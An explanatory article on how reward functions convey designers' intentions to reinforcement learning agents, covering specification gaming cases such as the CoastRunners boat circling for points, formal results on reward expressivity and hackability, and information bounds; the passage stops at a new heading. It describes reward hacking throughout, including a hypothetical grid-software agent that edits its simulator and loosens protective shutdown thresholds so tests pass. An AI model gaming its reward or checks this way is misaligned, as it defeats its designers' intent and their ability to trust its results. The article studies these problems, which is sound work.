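# Reward functions, human common sense and the transfer of intentions to AI agents

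## What a reward function tells an agent and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a number called reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, robots that walk or pick things up, and the language models behind chatbots. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. The reward function is a rule, written by a person, that specifies which events in the environment earn reward and how much.

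Designers convey their intentions to an agent mainly through a reward function, which conveys less than people tend to assume. A restaurant owner who asks a new waiter to serve the tables also expects the waiter to keep the furniture clean and the guests unharmed, and would find it strange to have to say so. A rule that gives one point per dish served includes none of these expectations. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the function the designer wrote, from the intended objective, which is everything the designer wants, including the parts too obvious to mention.

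### How the loop works

At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives that state and a reward, which is a single number. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a feedback loop in which the agent uses the new state and reward to adjust its policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, and then repeats the process, often millions of times. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

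A single reward matters little. The agent's training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the whole run, in which later rewards usually count for less. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives after 10 steps adds about 0.60 to the return, and the same reward after 13 steps adds about 0.51. Most environments involve chance, so the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Such a policy will take a lower reward now when doing so leads to later rewards that raise the expected return.

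A reward expresses the designer's valuation of what happened, although textbooks usually draw it as something the environment sends to the agent, which can make it look like a fact about the world. *Towards Responsible AI* points out that the states and actions in a run already determine the rewards, so the rewards add no information about what happened. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the consequence: the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". Training treats two runs with the same return as equally good, even if a person watching them would disagree.

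### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting trouble from this arrangement runs as follows.

1. People judge behaviour with a large stock of prior knowledge, most of which they never put into words.
2. A reward function contains only what its designer thought to write.
3. Training pushes the agent toward a higher return, so the agent is indifferent to whatever the reward function leaves out.
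4. An agent that optimises strongly can therefore satisfy the reward and miss the intent.

Premise 2 is close to a truism, and premise 3 follows from the definition of the return, at least for an agent trained to near the maximum. Premise 1 is the one that most needs empirical support. The conclusion also requires two unstated conditions. First, respecting the omitted thing must lower the agent's return, since otherwise the omission does no systematic harm. A robot with nothing to gain from breaking a vase, for example, will break it only by accident. Second, the agent must be capable enough to find the behaviour that gives a higher return.

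Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unwanted solution to a slightly faulty task, while a weaker algorithm would miss that solution and find one closer to what the designer intended. So a reward function that worked well enough with one agent can fail with a more capable one, even though the function hasn't changed.

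Sometimes a reward captures everything people want from an agent. A Go program is rewarded for winning, and winning is all that anyone wants from it. When AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, they welcomed the move. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as unwanted solutions and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. The difference is whether the task was specified correctly, which can't be determined from the agent's behaviour alone.

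### A waiter paid by the dish

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, offer an example that anyone who has eaten in a restaurant can check. A robot is to serve people at a dining table efficiently. Its reward function gives 1 point whenever it serves a dish, and discounting supplies the pressure to be quick. They invite the reader to stop for a minute and look for what could go wrong. Their own list, which they call incomplete, implies that the designer forgot to say at least this much:

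- Do not track dirt and oil onto the furniture, and clean yourself first if you have to.
- Do not knock over the cabinet of wine bottles in your hurry, or slide plates along the table into the glasses.
- If the electricity fails or some other emergency occurs, stop serving. Get out of the way, or help.
- Serve full dishes that somebody at the table wants, and do not split one dish into several small ones to raise the count.

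Calculating the return shows why the robot would do these things. Suppose the direct route to the table takes 10 steps and topples the wine cabinet, while the careful route takes 13. With the discount factor of 0.95 used above, the direct route has a return of 0.60 and the careful one 0.51. Breaking the bottles does not change either figure. More training would only make the robot's estimates of the two returns more accurate, which would confirm its choice of the direct route. Shah and Krasheninnikov stress that even a perfectly robust robot would have this incentive, so the problem they describe is not a failure to cope with unfamiliar situations.

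A common informal remedy is to have the robot do its job while changing as little else as possible. This might solve the problems with the dirt, the wine and the emergency, but not the one with the split dishes. It would also penalise changes that people want. A robot sent for coffee might go out and buy a cup, because making one would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker.

Their explanation of why designers forget such things is that most of the forgotten preferences concern what should stay the same. There are a great many of these, and the world normally satisfies them, so nobody notices having them. This probably limits what domain expertise can do. A head waiter would recognise every failure on the list at a glance, but recognising a failure is much easier than recalling in advance that it needs ruling out. The split dishes call for a different kind of foresight, the habit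 of asking what the cheapest way to earn one more point would be. People pick that up from watching reinforcement learning agents, and hardly at all from waiting tables. (The paper behind the post, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), proposes to recover some of the missing preferences from the way people have already arranged the room.)

### The boat that did not finish the race

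The waiter is a thought experiment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known real case, an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

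The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle and knocking over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

By the reward function's measure, the agent played better than humans. The people who chose that function knew reinforcement learning well and weren't careless. They used the game's existing score, which had worked well for human players. People who play a boat-racing game already understand that they are supposed to race, so the score didn't need to specify it.

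Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. To rule that out, the designers would have had to specify that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that people would not think to mention to a child.

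In another example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting an error in the simulated physics. The designer had assumed that the simulator worked correctly, probably without noticing the assumption. Krakovna and colleagues describe such assumptions as "details that simply never occurred to the designer", and they expect more of them as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. They also note that whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on the purpose. If a researcher is using a game to test how well an algorithm maximises a given score, exploiting a loophole is a legitimate solution.

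OpenAI considered several remedies, including a "common sense" reward function that an agent might infer from many similar games. Since racing games typically reward finishing, the inferred function would favour finishing too, regardless of how this particular game is scored. Clark and Amodei recognised that an agent that had learned from games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is serious.

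### How much people fill in

If human players supply most of the instruction themselves from prior knowledge, they should struggle when they can't use some of that knowledge. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a small browser game containing platforms, ladders, spikes, a hostile pink creature, a key and a door. The only reward comes when the player reaches the door after taking the key. The researchers told participants to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways that hid familiar cues but kept its underlying structure and shortest solution. In one further version, they changed how the ladders worked. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

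| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
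| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge of objects masked | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, so many participants gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Many who finished said they could do it only by memorising the game.

The order in which players reached the key and the door bears more directly on reward functions than their times do. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first and then to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 players reached the key before the door. Nobody had told either group that the key mattered, but the first group worked out the rule for success from the pictures because they knew what keys are for.

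The learning agent had no such knowledge. Dubey and colleagues compared it with people on a simpler game, because the full game was too hard for the agents of the time. They used an algorithm that seeks out novelty to cope with rare rewards. People finished the simpler game in just under 1 minute, with about 3,000 key presses. When new textures removed the familiar cues, they needed 2 minutes and about 6,500 presses. The agent took about 4 million actions in both versions. In further tests it did equally well without recognisable objects and without visible cues to what could bear weight or be climbed. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional neural network, which has an assumption of visual similarity built in.

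This is good evidence for the first half of premise 1, that people bring a great deal of knowledge to a task without noticing. It is weaker evidence about reward design, because the experiment measured how quickly people learn a game, and the knowledge it removed was mostly about how things behave. The experiment did not involve knowledge of what people care about, such as the value of an unbroken cabinet. People plausibly have just as much of this second kind of knowledge and notice it just as little, and the waiter example makes this more plausible, but Dubey and colleagues did not test it.

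Dubey and colleagues did report one result in which common sense was a disadvantage. They hid additional rewards in a very simple game with a robot and a princess. Thirty participants assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Dubey and colleagues read this as a warning that prior knowledge can narrow exploration. The boat race seems to show a benefit of the same habit. People pursue the goal they assume a game has, even when they leave points behind, so they miss hidden rewards but also finish the race instead of staying in the lagoon to collect points.

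### From fairy tales to contracts

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this worry long before these agents existed. When he wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined a machine that learns to direct a war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Wiener compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally, as in folklore and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

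Wiener's warning applies when people cannot step in because the machine acts too fast or its actions are irrevocable, a condition that later retellings tend to drop. In that case, he wrote, people need to be certain beforehand that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire" and not a mere imitation of it. The warning is more relevant to the bottle factory, whose owner discovers the problem six months late, than to the boat, which the researchers at OpenAI could watch.

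Wiener did not explain why a purpose is so hard to state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up that question in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. You rule out explosions, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump has a regret button and strongly avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

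Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. A human rescuer would not even think of the explosion as an option. Each patch therefore covers only the disaster the designer has just thought of. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This is hard to dispute for a device that can bring about almost any physically possible outcome, but it seems too strong for a robot that can only run on a rail between kitchen and table, which has far fewer ways to go wrong. How much a reward must contain in a given setting can be studied formally.

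Economists and lawyers find the same gap in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and drafting takes time. The agreement between a restaurant and its human waiter does not mention the wine cabinet, but it works because culture and law supply the missing terms. The waiter knows what a decent waiter does, and in a dispute a court can read into the agreement the terms that any reasonable person would have assumed it included.

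A reward function resembles a contract in that it rewards results, and it is incomplete for the same reasons. But it lacks the surrounding structure of a contract, so no custom of the trade fills the gaps in "1 point per dish" for an optimisation algorithm. The comparison suggests building agents that can connect a short instruction with the norms around it, as a waiter does, instead of writing ever longer contracts. However, an agent could work out every implied term correctly and still have no reason to honour any of them. Implied terms bind a human waiter partly because the waiter already shares the norms, and partly because ignoring them can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit.

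### Not knowing and not being moved

An agent that breaks a vase may lack some piece of knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but not use it when choosing what to do. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

An agent can lack knowledge about the world or about the people in it. The agent in the video game did not know at first that spikes kill, which is a fact about the world. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe an agent that lacks only knowledge about people. In their example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot has a complete model of its small world, so it correctly predicts that the vase will break, but it does not know that Alice would mind. To learn that, it needs information about Alice rather than a better model of vases.

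Now suppose that the agent does learn this, and can predict her dismay as accurately as it predicts the breakage. If it is still rewarded only for reaching the door, the shortest path still has the highest return. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists the agent's model of the environment and the reward signal as separate elements of a reinforcement learning system, and this separation makes the second failure possible. New knowledge improves the model but doesn't change the reward function. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that readers had taken his essay to claim that machines would fail to understand human values, when he had meant it to be about the goals one must get a machine to pursue.

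When an agent lacks the relevant knowledge, more data, a clearer description or a better method of inference may solve the problem, and a more capable agent may pick up the knowledge by itself. When the agent has the knowledge but does not act on it, more information will not help, greater capability makes the problem worse for the reason Krakovna and colleagues give, and the designer has to change what training rewards. A designer cannot tell from the broken vase alone which problem caused it. It was usually safe to assume ignorance with the agents of 2018, but language model agents have much of the common sense those agents lacked and can often say what the user would have objected to, so ignorance is no longer the obvious explanation.

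## Estimating how much information about intent a reward must contain

Changing the rewards used in training helps only if some reward function expresses the intended objective and the designer can supply enough information to identify that function. Researchers have worked out the first condition in fair detail. Results on the second depend heavily on what the agent is allowed to assume.

### Whether a reward can express the goal at all

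Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is true, a correct reward function existed for the boat in the lagoon, but nobody had found it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who first decides what she wants and then writes a reward for a learner, Bob. She may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Her reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues proved that all three kinds of description include some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

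No Markov reward can express the task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward determines which actions are best in each square. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal policies, then left and up are both best in every square, and a robot that zigzags between them scores just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is itself optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

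Adding the direction of the last move to the state easily fixes the grid problem, because a reward for repeating that direction is then enough. Similarly, a restaurant's rule of serving guests in the order they arrived requires a state that records that order, because a snapshot of the room does not show who came first.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that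 works in all of them, so Alice has to know where Bob will be working.

At the opposite extreme, the goal may be one particular policy that picks a fixed action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward for this always exists, namely +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But that reward already contains the right action for every state, so a designer who could write it would not need reinforcement learning.

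Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences over whole histories, and over lotteries between them, instead of preferences over policies. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
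- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when a coin flip might replace either of them with the same third prospect.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

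The first four are the classical conditions of expected utility theory. If a designer's preferences meet only those four, a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it would then require a complete memory of the run. The result also applies when the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does, which is the case that matters for reward design.

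*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled by these conditions, but it is still unclear how often real goals violate them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a reward cannot express a goal whose parts cannot be compared, as may be the case with justice and mercy. Hard limits can also violate the independence condition. For example, a restaurant owner might want to serve as many dishes as possible with at most one breakage per evening on average. The owner would then prefer a plan that yields 6 dishes and no breakages to one that yields 10 dishes and 2 breakages. If a coin flip decides whether the restaurant opens at all, the first plan averages 3 dishes and no breakages, and the second averages 5 dishes and 1 breakage. The second plan is now within the limit, so the owner's preference reverses,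 which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for agents that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another.

Most everyday goals can probably be expressed as a reward if the designer adds some memory to the state and assigns a penalty to each breakage. But the proof builds the reward from the designer's preferences between every pair of possible histories, and no designer can list those. In practice, then, the reward will be incomplete, and the question is how much harm the gaps do.

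### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

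If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy includes.

The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is even harder. The table shows one path the system could take. The starting values are illustrative, and no value can fall below 0.

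| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for the first half of the journey and then does damage, while its own total rises throughout. Someone who judged it by its early results would have approved it.

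The loss is modest if the omitted attribute cannot fall below 0. The main theorem concerns worlds in which pushing far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or uses more resources. In such a world, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result is therefore much less alarming for a serving robot on a rail than for a system that runs a large platform. Omitting an attribute does systematic harm only when attributes conflict, as they do here because they draw on a shared resource.

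Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires it to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

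Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, even when each version of the proxy names only two attributes, the one that currently matters most and the one that matters least. So each reward can be very short if the person can keep replacing it. This changes the expertise the designer needs, because noticing that well-being has become the scarce attribute requires knowing the community.

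Including too many features in a reward appears safer than including too few. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from their imperfect orders and sometimes overrides those orders. When the robot's model lacked features that the person cared about, overriding could leave the person worse off than if the robot had obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features made the robot lose some value early on, but it still reached the full benefit in the end.

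### When a proxy cannot be hacked

An incomplete proxy might still be safe if it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize this condition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return on the proxy while lowering it on the true reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable.

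Suppose a person wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned and values each at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only decision is which rooms to clean. A proxy can also be unhackable with somewhat inaccurate weights. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that weights them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

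The rule stops working once the robot can act at random. For example, under the previously safe proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has expected proxy and true returns of 0.5 each. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy is now hackable because it gives the first robot a higher return even though that robot's true return is lower.

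The first theorem in the paper generalises this. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Random policies allow those frequencies to vary smoothly in every direction, and under such variation two non-constant weighted sums that never rank two policies in opposite orders must produce the same ranking. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. With a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward, as long as the policies do not all behave identically.

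Skalse and colleagues point out that if the true reward is everything people value, a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes is a proxy for it and is bound to be hackable. They concede that their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict". It counts the dishwashing reward as hackable if some policy washes dishes badly but happens to solve climate change, even though no training run would find that policy. Because a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, the theorem rules out perfect safety from an incomplete reward but does not measure how much a designer must add to make serious harm unlikely.

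### Counting the bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to estimate how much information about intent a reward must contain. In their model, a designer sends the agent a proxy reward once, before the agent has learned about its environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the final outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, though the outcome may be a long record of everything the agent observes.

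Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random reward function will rearrange the world into something that suits nobody. The danger comes from competence applied to the wrong objective. The result uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
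|---|---|
| $o$ | An outcome |
| $r^*$ | The true reward, which scores each outcome from −1 to 1 and stands for the intended objective |
| $\hat r$ | The proxy reward that the agent maximises |
| $I(r^*;\hat r)$ | The mutual information between the two: how many bits about the true reward the proxy contains |
| $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ | Attainability: the chance that an agent which knows its environment and aims for outcome $o$ succeeds, averaged over the environments it might face |
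| $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ | The mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a fully informed agent maximises the best reward function that anyone could choose knowing nothing about $r^*$ |
| $V_0$ | The best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of $r^*$ |
| $V^\dagger$ | The safety threshold, somewhere from $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$; an expected true reward below it counts as catastrophic |
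| $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ | A coin that lands heads with probability $p$ |

Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\sup_o$ picks out the highest attainability of any outcome. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two coins it is

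$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(a)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The theorem's two main assumptions are that what the designer wants is statistically independent of what the environment makes possible, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from a single distribution.

The KL factor on the right grows with the number of bits needed to specify one acceptable outcome, which is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. The designer needs to specify a list of them as a contingency plan, because the agent may be unable to bring about any given one. The agent can then go down the list until it reaches an outcome it can attain. If each outcome is attainable with probability 1 in 1,000, the agent will go through about 1,000 entries on average. The first factor is the length of the list, and the second, the KL factor, is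 roughly the number of bits needed for each entry.

Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and the highest attainability is one in a million. The KL factor is $0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.99)$, or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives 2.33 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes and smaller than many phone photos.

### Where the prohibitive totals come from

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger estimate. They consider a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward counts power cuts and passed simulation tests, so the agent edits the simulator and loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. They suggest that describing one outcome for this agent might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, and they call the product of the two prohibitive.

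The formula gives totals of that size only for extreme inputs. In each row below, $V^\dagger$ is 0.5.

| $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ | Highest attainability | Least information required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | One in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in $10^{18}$ | 290,000 terabytes |
| $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ | One in a million | 1 million terabytes |

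A contingency plan with a billion entries is therefore not enough by itself. Most of the paper's total comes from the terabytes per entry, which seems to be the wrong measure. Writing out an outcome in full may well take terabytes, but the number of bits needed to point to some acceptable outcome depends only on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If 1 in 100 is acceptable, this is about 6.6 bits. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ must have nearly 5 trillion zeros immediately after the decimal point.

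Even that is not absurd if every possible string of log data counts as a separate outcome, since almost all such strings are gibberish and a capable agent could write gibberish to its logs. One short rule against gibberish would exclude nearly all of them, but the model can't use such a rule. It treats rewards as independent across outcomes, so learning that one string is bad provides no information about any other.

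Very low attainability is easier to defend, but it has the same problem. Suppose 60 guests each choose soup or salad on a whim, and the designer does not care which. If an outcome records every order, its attainability is at most 1 in $2^{60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$, because no robot controls their choices. With the other values as before, Theorem 1 then requires over 300,000 terabytes of information about what the designer wants from one evening's service. Nearly all of it would repeat, for each pattern of orders, that the wine cabinet should stay upright. Dividing the world into finer outcomes lowers their attainability but also makes it less believable that their rewards are independent.

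### What common sense does to the bound

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it with Theorem 2. There, the agent sorts outcomes into groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards for different groups. The bound keeps its form, but the attainability of a group, meaning the chance of ending up anywhere inside it, replaces the attainability of a single outcome. In the restaurant example, evenings that differ only in soup and salad form one group. If the robot can always achieve some well-served evening, the attainability of that group is 1 and the bound drops to 2.3 bits.

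They argue that grouping outcomes is unlikely to help the designer of the coding agent, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in an environment without chance. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

This holds for some obstacles, such as a kitchen without gas, which rules out every hot dish together. It fails for the guests, even if their whims are fixed in advance and merely unknown to the designer. Exactly one pattern of orders is then possible on any given evening, and a pattern that differs by a single salad is impossible. The group is certain to be attainable, while each member has only a one-in-$10^{18}$ chance. Real records of a running computer system are full of details like the salads, such as the exact times at which requests arrive, so grouping probably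 helps much more than the paper allows. How much more depends on how many differences between outcomes matter to people, which neither theorem estimates.

Theorem 1 excludes common sense in a second way. Because all rewards come from the same distribution, the agent starts with no reason to think that a burnt-down kitchen is worse than a clean one. An agent that already knows much about human preferences needs to learn only what is peculiar to this designer. That knowledge also had to come from somewhere, so it seems right to count the text from which a language model learned it as part of the message. But nobody had to write that text for this purpose, so it doesn't add to the designer's work.

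The assumption that preferences are independent of what is possible is also doubtful, because people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves. Shah and Krasheninnikov's proposal to infer preferences from a room people have already arranged relies on that connection.

Domain expertise affects the bound through attainability, because the average in $p_{\text{att}}$ runs over the environments that the designer cannot rule out. A head waiter who knows which dishes the kitchen can produce, and how an evening usually goes wrong, can rule out more environments and needs a shorter contingency plan. Abel and colleagues also found, for a different reason, that Alice must know Bob's environment.

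A low estimate does not make a safe reward easy to write. Theorem 1 gives only a minimum, so 300 kilobytes might not be enough, and a designer with room for 300 kilobytes may still not know what to put in them. The theorem does show that, under its assumptions, an agent with full knowledge of its environment needs far more guidance than the difficulty of naming one good outcome would suggest. The further conclusion that the amount is "prohibitive" depends on the agent being almost unable to generalise about what people want.

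### A crude reward and a weaker push

A short reward can still be useful if the agent does not pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then moves toward higher proxy reward but is penalised for straying from that starting point. The optimisation pressure $\lambda$ sets how much the proxy counts relative to the penalty. However few bits the designer can send, the agent can do better than $V_0$ with some proxy that fits in those bits and some positive $\lambda$. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

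The proof uses a very crude proxy, made by scaling the true reward down and adding much larger random noise. Under slight optimisation pressure, the agent shifts a little probability toward policies with high proxy reward. The noise favours good and bad policies equally, so its effects cancel on average, while the small contribution from the true reward consistently shifts probability toward better policies. Under strong pressure, the agent puts all its probability on the policy with the highest proxy reward, and with so much noise, that policy's score is mostly due to luck.

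Developers already limit how strongly they optimise a reward when they penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or when they stop training early. Both methods keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, which makes it less likely to find a solution that nobody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues see more promise in updating the reward while the agent works, a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also reached using a different model.

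Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a helpful level of pressure exists for some proxy, but it does not provide a way to find that level for a given proxy. The proxy's score can't be used to find it, because the score keeps rising after the benefit is gone. The designer has to check the agent's behaviour against the intended objective by some other means, such as having people who know the task review what the agent does.

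## Writing a reward by hand and the errors experts make

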